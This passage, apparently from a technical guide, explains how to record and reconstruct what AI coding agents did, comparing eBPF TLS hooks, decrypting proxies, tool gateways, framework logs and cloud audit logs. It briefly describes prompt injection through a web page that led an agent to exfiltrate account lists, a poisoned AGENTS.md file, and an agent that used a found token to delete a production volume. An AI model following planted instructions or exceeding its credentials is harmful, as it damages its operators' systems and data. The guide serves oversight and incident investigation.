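The recorder has to be running when the agent sends the request, because saved encrypted packets are little help unless somebody also saved the connection's keys.

### Hooks on the TLS library

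Most programs leave encryption to a library. In OpenSSL and its offshoot BoringSSL, a program calls `SSL_write` to send text and `SSL_read` to receive it. On Linux, an eBPF program can run whenever a process calls one of these functions. The kernel places a breakpoint, called a uprobe, at the start of the function. For the deletion, this happens:

1. The agent calls `SSL_write` with the memory address and length of its request.
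2. The processor hits the breakpoint and switches to the kernel, which runs the eBPF program.
3. The eBPF program copies the request into a buffer for the recorder, along with the time and the process and thread IDs.
4. The agent continues, and `SSL_write` encrypts the request and sends it to the socket.
5. To get the reply, the agent calls `SSL_read` with the address of an empty buffer. A second breakpoint, on the function's return, lets an eBPF program copy the decrypted text from that buffer.

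Recording the request this way requires administrator rights but no change to the agent. The kernel supplies the process ID, so the investigator knows which process sent the request. The recorded text may still need decoding, because programs often compress the body and HTTP/2 compresses headers using a table that the two ends build up during the connection. A recorder that starts after the connection opens may be unable to read the path of a later request.

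### How AgentSight links a reply to what follows

*AgentSight* combines this hook with a record of the agent's system calls, including those that start programs, open files and make connections. An eBPF filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes. AgentSight then uses three clues to link a reply from the model to later activity:

- whether the process that acted is the agent or one of its descendants;
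- whether the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- whether a filename, web address or command from the reply appears among the arguments of a later system call.

A second language model reads the linked events and reports anything suspicious.

These clues would work well if the model proposed a curl command and the agent ran it at once. If the agent waited eight seconds for a person to approve the command, the time window would not help, but the command's text would still match. The invented deletion is harder to match because the agent sends it from its own process. The arguments of `connect` contain only the provider's IP address, so they match nothing in a reply that names a volume. The investigator would have to find the volume's identifier in the plaintext of both the reply and the request.

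The developers tested AgentSight in three case studies. In the first, a coding agent had to build a C project whose README led it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the page to the outgoing connection, reduced 521 events to 37, and its second model flagged an attack. The other two studies involved an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents that delayed each other by locking files.

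The paper's claim that the three clues together establish causes definitively is too strong, because each clue is a heuristic and the case studies include no count of wrong or missed links.

### How AgentLoupe labels processes, files and sockets

An agent's actions can also take effect much later. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script and adds it to cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule. Cron starts the script an hour later, which is far outside AgentSight's time window, and cron isn't a descendant of the agent.

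AgentLoupe handles this by attaching a label to whatever the agent touches. It hooks the same TLS functions and looks for keywords that mark a prompt or a reply. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives the sending thread a numbered label, which then spreads by fixed rules:

1. A child process inherits its parent's label.
2. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
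3. A process that later opens or executes the file takes the label from it.
4. When a labelled process connects or sends, the socket gets the label, and a process that receives from the socket takes it.

If label 17 covers the exchange in which the agent wrote the script, the script's file carries 17. When cron runs the script, the new process takes 17 from the file and passes it to any socket it opens. AgentLoupe keeps these labels in kernel tables on the host and adds nothing to the network traffic, so the provider never receives them.

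Labels could easily spread to everything on a busy machine. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a fresh label for each independent prompt and recording a reference to the old one. It also stops labels from passing between sessions and older labels from replacing newer ones, but logs the blocked transfers so that the connection isn't lost.

Bao and colleagues tested two delayed attacks. In the cron case, AgentLoupe traced the later shell and its network connection to the conversation that had produced the script. The connection was loopback, so it never left the machine. In the other, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

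The cron test also shows how coarse a label can be. Its five exchanges with the model belonged to a single session chain, so an investigator might still have to work out which one led to a particular connection. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They also leave a side-by-side test against other tools on such attacks for future work, so their claim that AgentSight would miss both is based on AgentSight's design.

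The two papers compared running times. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on similar but not identical tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, its developers' test (3 runs) | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues' test (5 runs) | AgentLoupe (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentLoupe's average overhead is 6.7%, in line with the paper's claim of under 8%. Differences of a percentage point or two probably mean little, because compiling with AgentLoupe's labelling turned off took 0.1% less time than compiling with no tool. The overhead of either tool looks low enough to leave it on.

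*Agent-Warden* also passes markers through files. It reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs of a staged test on each of its configurations, with 0.2% to 3.5% overhead. However, it does not record sockets, and the paper lists network endpoints as future work, so it could show that a script came from an agent but not that the script contacted another host. Its file markers also disappear when the machine restarts.

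### What the hooks keep of other requests

AgentSight and AgentLoupe use the TLS hook mainly to read the agent's conversation with its model. The deletion went to a different service, so the investigator needs to know whether the recorder also keeps that traffic.

AgentSight's hook can record a deletion request before it is encrypted. In eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), AgentSight's developers captured Claude Code's exchanges with its model and also the log entries it posted to Datadog, a monitoring company. The hook would capture a deletion request sent through the same library in the same way. AgentLoupe is less likely to record the request, because Bao and colleagues describe keeping plaintext that AgentLoupe classifies as a prompt, a reply or a tool call, and a `volumeDelete` request to a cloud provider is none of those. AgentLoupe would still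 have the model's tool call and a labelled socket, which are good evidence of what the agent meant to send.

Long requests may also be recorded incompletely. An agent sends the whole conversation to the model each time, so its requests keep growing. If each exchange adds 10 kilobytes, the 50th request is 500 kilobytes. AgentSight's hook copies at most 512 kilobytes per call to the library, and AgentLoupe's limit is about 128 kilobytes. If the agent passes each request to the library in one call, AgentLoupe's copies are cut off from around the 13th request. The newest message comes last, so the cut can remove the result of the latest tool call. AgentLoupe flags incomplete records.

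A hook also misses any program whose TLS functions it can't find or doesn't support. Many agents include their own copy of the TLS library in the program file, where a recorder made for the system's shared copy won't find it. According to its README, AgentSight now handles this for several common agents, including Claude Code. Programs written in Go or Rust often use TLS code without `SSL_write` or `SSL_read`, as the makers of Heron, a similar recorder, pointed out on Product Hunt. Some tools add separate support for other TLS code. For example, eCapture covers several libraries and has a dedicated mode for Go.

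AgentSight can't use eBPF to trace Cursor, the agent that deleted PocketOS's volume. But Cursor deleted the volume by running curl, so on a Linux machine, a hook on curl's TLS library could have recorded the deletion request, though not the model's reply that led to it.

*AgentSight* describes its observation points as tamper-proof. That is reasonable for system calls, since a process can't open a connection without the kernel. It is less reasonable for the TLS library, which runs inside the process, because a program can encrypt its traffic with other code.

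An empty log can also have a simple cause. eunomia's first attempts to capture Claude Code by name returned nothing, partly because the thread that handled the traffic had a different name. Later, a minute of recording contained no conversation with the model because nobody had sent a new message during that minute, though the developers had suspected a second, hidden TLS path. Before relying on a hook, it is worth making the agent send one known request to an outside service and checking that the whole request appears in the log.

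### Proxies that decrypt outgoing traffic

An ordinary proxy passes encrypted traffic along without reading it. A decrypting proxy acts as the server towards the agent and as the client towards the real server. mitmproxy, a widely used open-source example, works like this:

1. The agent asks the proxy for a connection to the provider, and the proxy replies that the connection is open.
2. The agent begins a TLS handshake and gives the provider's server name.
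3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the provider and reads the provider's certificate.
4. The proxy creates a certificate with the same names, signs it with its own certificate authority and completes the handshake with the agent.
5. The agent sends the deletion. The proxy decrypts it, records it, encrypts it again and forwards it. The reply returns the same way.

The agent accepts the substitute certificate only if its machine trusts the proxy's certificate authority, so the operator has to install that authority's certificate beforehand. The operator must also route the traffic through the proxy. Programs can ignore a proxy setting, so it is safer to redirect their connections with firewall rules or block any that bypass the proxy.

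A decrypting proxy covers every program that sends traffic through it, whichever TLS library the program uses. But it identifies the sender only by address and port, so the investigator has to match the port with host A's socket record to find the process.

A decrypting proxy may not log request bodies by default, even when they are needed to identify an operation. GitHub's *SSL Bump* documents a proxy for agents that logs full web addresses but exposes request and reply bodies only if the operator turns that on. For many services, the method and path are enough to identify an operation. But a provider like Railway takes every operation at one path, so the log would show a POST to `/graphql/v2` for both the deletion and the harmless read.

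Some programs accept only a particular certificate (certificate pinning) and refuse to connect through the proxy. Operators usually exempt the sites these programs contact, which leaves those requests unrecorded. GitHub's proxy also doesn't support HTTP/3, which runs over UDP instead of TCP. *ShieldNet* (2026), which records agents' tool traffic to detect attacks, blocks UDP on port 443 so that programs can't use HTTP/3 to avoid its proxy. It also keeps the raw packets, so it has some record of connections that the proxy failed to decrypt. ShieldNet filters out traffic such as package updates as noise, but an investigator might want to keep it, because installing a package can be one of the agent's effects.

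Anyone who obtains the authority's private key can impersonate any website to the machines that trust it. GitHub creates a new authority for each session, limits it to one day and installs it only in the agent's container. Its documentation still advises against decryption on shared infrastructure or when running untrusted code or AI agents, even though the firewall is meant for agents. Running the proxy on a separate machine would keep the key further from the agent, but the proxy would still hold everyone's traffic in plaintext.

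### Gateways for tool calls

A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes one in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on code repositories. The agent runs in its own container and sends each tool call to the gateway. The gateway starts the tool servers, forwards each call and logs what the agent invoked. It also holds the servers' credentials, which the agent never receives.

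A gateway log entry records the tool the agent named and the arguments it supplied, such as `delete_volume` and a volume identifier, so it is much easier to read than captured network traffic. The gateway can also log the call's identifier and trace context, which tie the entry to a particular step in the agent's run. The HTTP request that the tool server sends next doesn't pass through the gateway. A faulty server could delete the wrong volume or send the request twice, and the gateway's log would still show one correct-looking call.

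The gateway also does not record anything the agent does without going through it. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and ran curl, so a gateway for MCP tools would have recorded nothing. GitHub's design makes bypassing the gateway harder by keeping credentials away from the agent. It also adds a firewall that logs the destinations of network traffic and a proxy that logs requests to the model. If a curl request got through, the firewall would log its destination but could not log its contents without decrypting the traffic.

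GitHub's system also delays changes to GitHub itself. While the agent runs, a tool server only stores the issues and comments the agent tries to create. After the agent exits, other software limits their number, removes unwanted content such as web addresses and publishes what is left. If the invented agent opened its issue this way, its tool call would only propose the issue. A different process would send the real request later, possibly with different text, or might not send one at all. The investigator would need the log of that later stage to know what GitHub received.

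### Logs from the agent's framework

The simplest method is to record what the framework already has. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran a command-line agent in a mode that writes one entry per event, including each message, tool call with its arguments, and result. In such a log, the deletion appears next to the instruction that prompted it and the model's next message. This method needs no certificates or administrator rights, and it works with agents whose traffic a hook can't read.

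The framework's log records what the framework passed to a tool, though, and often nothing of what the tool did. If the agent runs `python cleanup.py`, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed. If the script deleted three volumes and printed only "done", the log would not show the deletions.

*Agent-Warden* tested this limit with Langfuse, a tool that records an application's calls to models and tools. An agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and a separate program on the host later read it. Langfuse recorded the agent's own activity but not the later read, because nobody had added tracing to the other program. The log is also weak evidence of what the agent did if the agent can write to it or turn logging off. The operator can reduce that risk by sending each entry to another machine as the framework writes it.

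Which recorder captures the deletion therefore depends on how the agent carries it out:

| How the agent deletes the volume | TLS hook or decrypting proxy | Tool gateway | Framework log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request from its own process | Request and reply | Nothing | Tool call and result |
| Runs curl | Request and reply | Nothing | Command and printed output |
| Runs a script that sends the request | Request and reply | Nothing | Command and printed output |
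| Calls a local tool server | Request and reply | Tool call and result | Tool call and result |
| Calls a remote tool server | Tool call and result | Tool call and result | Tool call and result |

The first column assumes that the hook covers the process and its library, or that the proxy receives the traffic and keeps bodies. The gateway column assumes that the agent's shell doesn't run behind the gateway. (When the model's provider runs the tool, all of these recorders depend on what the provider reports back.)

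For an agent that can run commands, a hook or proxy has the best chance of recording the actual request, and a framework log helps explain why the agent sent it. If all the agent's tools are remote, the hook records little that the framework log doesn't.

### What it costs to keep the text

A plaintext log can expose credentials and private data. eunomia's capture of Claude Code included the authorization header, which contains the token that gives access to the account. Anyone who reads such a log before the token expires can act as the agent. Prompts and replies may also contain source code, customer records or pasted passwords.

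Repetition makes this worse, because each request resends the conversation so far. In the conversation that grows by 10 kilobytes an exchange, 50 requests total 12.75 megabytes, although the conversation is only 500 kilobytes. A password in the first message appears in the log 50 times, and removing it means deleting every copy.

AgentSight's README warns users to treat its logs and databases as sensitive. By default, its `record` command saves them in the current directory, which is often the agent's working directory. It would be safer to move them somewhere the agent can't read, encrypt them and set a date to delete them.

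The investigator may need to know which token the agent used, so the recorder can replace the token with a keyed hash instead of just removing it before storing the request. The hash is calculated from the token and a secret key, and doesn't reveal the token. The investigator can hash a suspected token with the same key and compare the results. Removing personal data from request bodies is harder, because a customer number may be the only sign of whose record the agent changed. An organisation could keep full bodies for requests that change something and only the method, path and time for the rest, provided it can tell which requests change something.

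Studying the encrypted traffic instead also intrudes on privacy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews work in which researchers used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to infer the topics of conversations with a model, and even to reconstruct some replies. These methods give probabilities, can't identify the process or user responsible, and wouldn't give an investigator the text of the deletion request.

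### The deletion as it now appears

Suppose a TLS hook was running on host A during the invented run, and the cloud provider's API works like Railway's. The socket record had an address and some byte counts. The investigator now also has this, with the address path and the body taken from the PocketOS command that Abdelwahab printed and the other details invented:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
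| Process | Agent, process 4127 on host A |
| Request sent | 14:05:22.310 |
| Method and path | `POST /graphql/v2` |
| Token | Removed, keyed hash `9c1e07…` |
| Request body | `{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}` |
| Reply received | 14:05:22.684 |
| Response code | 200 |
| Response identifier | `req-7f31c0` |
| Reply body | `{"data":{"volumeDelete":true}}` |

This rules out the harmless 89-byte read. It shows that process 4127 asked the provider to delete a particular volume and received a reply 374 milliseconds later. Without a reply, the investigator couldn't tell whether the provider had received the request, because a connection can fail before the request arrives or after the provider has acted on it.

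The record doesn't prove that the volume is gone. The Railway customer meirelon found that a volume can stay in the list after `volumeDelete` returns `true`. The response code doesn't prove the deletion either, for reasons that depend on the provider.

A recorded request may name a service that never received it, because a different server replied. This could happen in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, where the agent's outgoing HTTPS traffic went to a stand-in server in the laboratory so that it couldn't affect anything outside. On an ordinary machine, the provider's certificate makes this unlikely, but the investigator should check whether anyone had installed an extra certificate authority.

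The response identifier is the most useful field for the next step. Many services return one in a header, though the header's name varies. If the provider logs the same identifier, its support staff can look up `req-7f31c0` and find out what their system did with the request.

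## Effects inside a third-party service

The TLS hook on host A recorded the deletion request and a reply of `true`. The volume was on the cloud provider's machines, where no recorder on host A could follow the request. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines what web requests and responses mean, treats this separation as deliberate. A client deals with an interface, and whatever lies behind it is "intentionally hidden by the server".

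### Why host capture stops at the provider

Installing whole-system capture requires administrator rights on the machine. A cloud customer has only an access token, which lets a program call the operations the provider offers. A customer who rents a virtual machine can run capture in that machine's operating system, but the software that creates and deletes volumes runs on other computers, which only the provider's staff can administer.

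Even if the provider ran capture on those computers, the result would be hard to use because the computers serve many customers at once. Bates and colleagues describe Parse, a company then owned by Facebook, which ran the server side of more than 180,000 mobile apps. A user's request passed through a load balancer, a web server and an application server, which then queried databases and could prompt other servers to send notifications. Such a service typically keeps different customers' records in the same databases. Kernel capture doesn't distinguish individual records, so an unauthorised read of sensitive ones looks the same as a legitimate read.

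The major cloud and code-hosting companies also don't offer their customers a provenance graph of these internal machines. A descendant query from the agent therefore ends at host A's socket, even if more happened afterwards. Wong and Chen recommend marking such a boundary as a limit of the record instead of treating it as evidence that nothing happened. Reporting that "the graph shows no further effects" would be misleading, because the graph doesn't cover anything past that socket.

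### Later work under other accounts

A request can also set off work that continues long after the reply. Suppose the issue that the agent opened at the code-hosting service had these consequences:

| Time | Action | Account used |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:10 | The agent opens the issue | Owner of the agent's token |
| 14:06:12 | The service emails 40 project members | The service's notification system |
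| 14:06:15 | A build starts | The build system's own account |
| 14:11:40 | The build publishes a new package | A publishing credential stored with the project |
| 02:00 the next day | A scheduled job copies open issues to a spreadsheet | The employee who set up the job |

Only the 14:06:10 action corresponds to a request from host A. An investigator who searches the service's log for actions by the owner of the agent's token will find that action and miss the other four. Deleting the issue wouldn't undo those four, because the emails, the package and the copy in the spreadsheet would remain.

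Some providers label part of this later work. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, has an audit log called CloudTrail. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives the example of CloudFormation, a service that creates a group of resources from a template. One `CreateStack` call to CloudFormation can lead to further calls that create virtual machines, databases and disks. CloudTrail also logs those calls, and its `invokedby` field identifies any that an AWS service made on the customer's behalf.

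The investigator can see from the `invokedby` field that CloudFormation created a database, but not necessarily whose `CreateStack` call was responsible. If the agent and a colleague each created a stack in the same minute, CloudFormation's calls for both stacks would have the same `invokedby` value. The investigator would have to separate them by other details, such as the labels that CloudFormation attaches to each stack's resources.

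### Could a provider join a SPADE network?

A provider could, in principle, run SPADE on its own machines and answer customers' queries as hosts B and C do. The invisibility of its internal effects would then look like a matter of policy. To make this work, the provider would have to supply:

- the details of each customer connection, recorded where its load balancers accept them, so that host A's network artifact has a match;
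- the graph of every internal machine that handles requests, because one missing machine breaks the path;
- a query service that stops each customer from reading about the others.

The internal graphs would expose the layout of the provider's systems, which an attacker would find useful. That gives the provider a good reason to refuse, but suppose it agreed. A query from the agent might then return this path, written in the direction the data moved:

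`agent (A) → load balancer → API server → database process → data file`

The API server would have the same problem as the order service on host B, on a larger scale, because an ancestor query on the data file would return other customers' connections too. The provider would have to filter those out, but its kernels don't record which customer sent which request. That information is in the access token, which only the API software reads.

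After filtering, the customer would have a path from its own connection to a database file. The path would be some evidence that the request got past the load balancer and that the API server then wrote to the database. It might also lead to a process that copies the data file to another site, which would help someone looking for backups. But the graph would have no node for the volume. If the provider updates a usage counter whenever a customer lists volumes, listing them and deleting one could produce the same path.

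The provider could add detail with trace contexts or by interpreting its own database traffic. The useful result would be a record of the customer, operation and object for each request. A service audit log can supply that without exposing the provider's internal machines, so the case for a provider-wide provenance graph is weak even if the provider is willing. Customers would probably gain more by asking for audit logs that include the request identifier and their own trace context.

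Provenance recorded inside the database would be more informative, because it could follow individual records. Bates and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers had known how to build such databases for over a decade, yet mainstream database services had hardly adopted the idea. They took this as a sign that database developers weren't interested.

### What a response establishes

Without a graph, the earliest evidence of an effect is usually the provider's reply. HTTP replies begin with a status code, and Fielding defines three that matter most after a request to delete something:

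| Code | General meaning | After an HTTP `DELETE` |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | The server has carried out the action, and the body describes its status |
| 202 Accepted | The server accepted the request but hasn't finished processing it | The action will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet |
| 204 No Content | The request succeeded and there is nothing more to send | The server has carried out the action |

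`DELETE` asks the server only to remove the association between an address and whatever the address led to, so that is all "carried out" means here. Fielding compares it to the Unix command `rm`, which removes a file's name from a directory. The server may or may not destroy the underlying data or free the storage. A 204 therefore supports the claim that the volume is no longer available at this address, but not that the data is gone. The volume may still be recoverable, and a company that told an agent to erase a customer's personal data can't rely on the 204 as proof of erasure.

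A 202 response establishes even less, because the server might still refuse the action when it processes it. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the reply should describe the current state of the work and give an address where the client can check on it. The investigator can look for that address in the recorded reply and see whether the agent ever requested it. If it didn't, any success it reported may refer to a job that the provider later rejected.

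Creating a resource tends to leave better evidence. When a POST request creates one, the server should return a 201 status and a `Location` header with the new resource's address. For the invented issue, that address might be `/issues/88`, where the investigator can find the effect.

This assumes that the service uses status codes as the standard defines them. Railway's API can return 200 for a denied operation, so the investigator has to read the response body. A code in the 500s means that the server failed to fulfil an apparently valid request, but the request may still have changed something. For example, the server may have created the issue and then failed while notifying people about it.

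An investigator should read the addresses of GET requests before discarding them as harmless. The HTTP standard calls GET a "safe" method, meaning essentially read-only, but some web editing software puts the action in the address, as in `page?do=delete`. The standard requires the site's owner to block such an action when it arrives as a GET. If the owner hasn't done so, any program that follows every link may delete pages.

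A success code describes only the moment when the server processed the request. Another user may have changed the same object a second later. Checking the object again shows its current state, but not who put it in that state.

### When no response arrives

Suppose the agent sends the POST that opens the issue, waits 30 seconds and gives up. There are several possibilities:

- the request never reached the service;
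- the service received it but failed to create the issue;
- the service is still working on it;
- the service created the issue, but the reply got lost.

Host A's record can look the same in every case: encrypted bytes went out and no reply came back. A packet capture might show that the other end acknowledged the bytes, which rules out their being lost on the way. But the acknowledgement comes from the machine that accepted the connection, often a load balancer, and doesn't show that the issue-tracking software received anything.

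The agent's software now has to decide whether to try again. Fielding calls a method idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. PUT, which replaces the state of a resource, and DELETE are both idempotent, so a client can repeat them automatically after a lost reply. POST isn't, and a client shouldn't repeat one automatically unless it can tell that doing so is safe. Some clients guess that it's safe, and might resend a POST if a previously idle connection closes before any of the reply arrives.

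A retry of a request to create an issue can happen at several levels. The HTTP library may resend the request without informing the agent, so the agent's log shows one tool call while the service may have two issues. Or the model may receive a timeout error and call the tool again, so the log shows two calls. In both cases the number of issues depends on whether the first request succeeded, which the agent's records don't show.

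Even an idempotent retry can make the record misleading, because the reply may differ though the intended effect is the same. If the agent's first DELETE succeeds but the reply gets lost, the second may return 404 ("not found"). On its own, the 404 suggests that the agent deleted nothing. Together with the earlier timeout, it is some evidence that the first attempt worked, but somebody else may have deleted the object, or the agent may have had the wrong address.

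### Idempotency keys

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard way to make a POST safe to repeat. The client creates a unique value for the action and sends it in a header:

`Idempotency-Key: "8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324"`

If the code-hosting service supported this header, the lost reply would cause no harm:

1. The agent's software sends the POST with the key. The service hasn't received this key before, so it creates issue 88 and remembers the key.
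2. The reply gets lost, and the agent's software times out.
3. The software sends the same POST with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key and replies as it would to a completed request. It doesn't create another issue.

The service can also store a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum of its body, to detect a client that reuses a key for something else. The proposal recommends these replies:

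| Situation | Recommended reply |
|---|---|
| Same key and body, original request finished | A reply consistent with the original having succeeded |
| Same key and body, original request still running | 409, a conflict |
| Same key, different body | 422, an error |
| No key where the service requires one | 400, an error |

An AI agent can easily break the scheme. If the model rewrites the issue's text when it retries, it may change a few words. The service would then return 422 if the request carried the old key, or treat it as a new action and create a second issue if the key was new. The software around the model should therefore save the original request and its key, and resend both unchanged. The tool server can't always do this alone, because an MCP client repeats an interrupted call under a new request ID, and the server may create a new key for it.

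Keys also expire. Jena and colleagues let each service set its own expiry period, which it should publish. If a service deletes keys after 24 hours and the agent resumes an interrupted job two days later, the retry creates a duplicate.

Two recorded POSTs with the same key are strong evidence of one intended action. Resending the request to find out what happened is risky because, if the original never arrived, the investigator's copy will carry out the action. Searching for the issue or asking the provider to look up the key is safer.

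The proposal was still a working draft in October 2026, and a client can't assume that a service will honour the header unless the service documents support for it. Many payment companies already use such keys, under various names. According to the draft's list, which nobody has independently checked, Stripe and Adyen use `Idempotency-Key`, PayPal uses `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the request body. Anyone searching captured traffic for keys needs to know which name the service uses.

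### What an audit log includes by default

A service's reply covers one request and reaches only the client that sent it, while the service's audit log can cover every request under the customer's account, including those from machines where nobody was recording. The log is the best evidence a customer can get of most effects inside a third-party service, but its quality depends heavily on settings chosen before the incident.

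CloudTrail divides customers' activity into types of events. Management events are operations on resources themselves, such as creating a network or attaching a policy to an account. Data events are operations on what the resources hold, such as adding, changing or deleting an item in a table in DynamoDB, AWS's database service. Insights events are alerts about unusual rates of calls or errors.

| | Management events | Data events | Insights events |
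|---|---|---|---|
| Logged by default | Yes | No | No |
| Extra charge | No, for the 90-day history and one delivered copy | Yes | Yes |
| In the 90-day event history | Yes | No | No |

An agent that deletes an entire DynamoDB table therefore leaves an entry in the free log. If it instead deletes all 10,000 items one at a time, the customer loses the same data, but the free log has no entry for any of the deletions. Individual deletions are logged only if the customer added the table to a trail, a setting that delivers events to the customer's own storage, before the deletions happened.

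According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, the event history is also limited to the past 90 days and is kept separately for each Region (a geographical area in which AWS runs its services). If an agent ran on 1 June and nobody noticed the damage until 15 September, 106 days later, the entry would be gone. If the agent created a server in a Region that the company never uses, a search of the usual Region wouldn't find it. A trail that covers all Regions solves both problems, because it records events from every Region in files that the customer can keep for as long as it likes.

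AWS delivers log files to a trail about five minutes after a call on average, but doesn't guarantee this. An investigator who checks one minute after the deletion and finds no entry can therefore conclude very little. If the storage for the log files is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver them for 30 days, so a gap in the files may be filled later.

An agent with broad permissions might also be able to change the log settings or delete the stored files. The event history is a useful backup because customers can't edit it and changes to a trail don't affect it. CloudTrail's integrity check can show whether anyone has altered a trail file since delivery. A company with several AWS accounts can also set up one trail for all of them, which individual accounts can't modify or delete. If agents run in one of these individual accounts and have no access to the log storage, they can't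 alter or delete the record.

The log may still lack the value that the agent replaced. A CloudTrail entry describes a call, so it can show that an agent changed a setting without showing the earlier value. The investigator would have to get that value from a backup, a version history or a separate configuration record.

As of 2025, GitHub kept most entries in an organisation's audit log for 180 days, but kept Git events, such as pushes and clones, for only seven. Google kept most logs for Workspace, its suite of email and office software, for six months, and entries took minutes to days to appear, depending on the log. For many administrative settings, Google's log includes both the old value and the new one. For a document edit, it shows who made the edit and when, but investigators have to get the earlier text from the document's version history. These terms change, so checking them before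 an incident leaves time to export the logs to longer-term storage.

When a service charges extra for detailed logs, some customers may lack the records they need to detect an intrusion. In July 2023, Microsoft disclosed that intruders based in China had got into email accounts at about 25 organisations. The US State Department had noticed the intrusion through log entries that record access to individual messages, which at the time came only with Microsoft's more expensive licences. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to include more detailed logs at no extra charge and to raise the standard retention period from 90 days to 180. The longer period applies to records created since October 2023, and Microsoft began extending the message-access entries to standard licences in 2024.

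An agent that only reads messages changes nothing in the mailbox, so an investigator can't find the access by comparing the mailbox before and after. If the service doesn't log reads, the customer may have no evidence that the agent read something it shouldn't have.

### The account in the log is not the agent's run

An audit log attributes each request to a user or an application, which the service usually identifies from the access token. Suppose an engineer and three agents all use a token for an account named `deploy-bot`, and each deletes a volume on the same afternoon. The log correctly records four deletions by `deploy-bot`, but doesn't show which one the engineer made.

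Other log fields may help. Many audit logs include the sender's network address, which can distinguish agents on different hosts but not agents behind the same gateway. If a remote tool server sent the request, the address belongs to that server. Some logs also include the `User-Agent` header, which identifies the client software. This is weak evidence because the client chooses the text, and Fielding acknowledges that one program can present itself as another.

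The better solution is to give each run its own credential. On AWS, a program can exchange its normal identity for temporary credentials and choose a name for the session. CloudTrail then includes that name in the identity it records for each call:

`arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent/run-0412`

Here `agent` is the role, which all the runs share, and `run-0412` identifies one run. The software that starts the agent should choose the name, since an agent that can choose its own could use another run's name. An investigator can also use GitHub's enterprise audit log, which includes a hash of the token used for a request. If the operator issues a new token for each run and keeps a list of the hashes, the investigator can look up which run used the token.

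This works only if the agent can't obtain other credentials. Even if the operator in the PocketOS case had given the agent its own carefully named credential, the deletion would still have appeared under the owner of the token the agent found.

The run's identity can also be lost in later steps. In the invented example, a per-run token would show that the agent opened the issue, but the build would still publish its package with the project's stored credential. To connect the package to the agent, the investigator would need the build system's record of what triggered the build.

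## Matching the records and judging whether the account is complete

Suppose an investigator has host A's provenance graph, a log of the requests the agent sent, and the audit logs of the services it used. To compile a list of the agent's effects from these records, the investigator has to decide which entries describe the same event.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes an invocation (sending a request) from a committed mutation (a lasting change at the service). A request log records invocations, and an audit log records mutations. One invocation can produce zero, one or several mutations, so counting requests doesn't give the number of effects.

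### From three records to one list

1. Write down the scope: the run, its start and end times, the services it could reach and the credentials it held.
2. List every outside connection in the host graph that belongs to the agent or a program it started, and check that the request log has at least one request for each. A connection without requests suggests that the recorder missed some traffic.
3. Pick out the writes in the request log, meaning requests that ask a service to change something. Judge by the operation, because the HTTP method can mislead.
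4. Look for each write in the log of the service that received it, using the strongest available join key.
5. Search in the other direction. List every write in the services' logs under the run's credentials, and look for each one in the request log.
6. Combine the writes from steps 3 and 5, counting each matched pair once.
7. For each log, find out whether it covered that kind of operation for the whole run.

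Step 5 is easy to skip, but without it the investigator can't find an effect that the host never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends comparing an agent's log with an independent record in both directions. The idea comes from financial auditing, where occurrence means the recorded events happened and completeness means the books include every event. Step 4 tests occurrence and step 5 tests completeness.

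### Join keys from strongest to weakest

| Join key | What it identifies | What to arrange before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the changed object | The thing that changed | Record request and reply bodies, and turn on the service's logging for that kind of object |
| Request identifier returned by the service | One call | Record reply headers, and check that the service logs the same identifier |
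| Idempotency key | One intended action, including retries | Have the software save a key before it sends the request, to a service that accepts and logs keys |
| Credential issued for this run alone | The run | Issue the credential, note its public identifier and keep other credentials away from the agent |
| Time plus endpoint | A moment at one service | Synchronise the host's clock and log its name lookups |

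The object's identifier comes first because it leads directly to the effect. The investigator can use it to check the object's present state, find a backup and search for later changes. It works best for creations and deletions, which normally happen once per object. If three people edited the same issue in one afternoon, the issue number matches all three edits, so the investigator also needs a request identifier.

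Some logs record an action but not what it acted on. *Auditable Agents (2026)* describes a database call as "covered" but not "recoverable" when the log records the call without its arguments or results. Even a detailed log can have such gaps, since CloudTrail omits a request's parameters entirely if they exceed 100 KB, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

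A request identifier matches exactly one call. For actions that make changes, AWS explains that CloudTrail's record of the response includes the same request identifiers that the client received. But the investigator can't use the identifier if the response never reached the client. Williams (2017) raised this problem with the payment company Stripe in *idempotency key with webhooks*, noting that the client then can't recognise the events resulting from a successful call.

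Stripe announced in *The request field of the Events object* (2017) that event records would include both the request identifier and the idempotency key. The client chooses the key, so it still has the key when a reply goes missing. The key is therefore better than the request identifier for matching a timed-out request to its event record.

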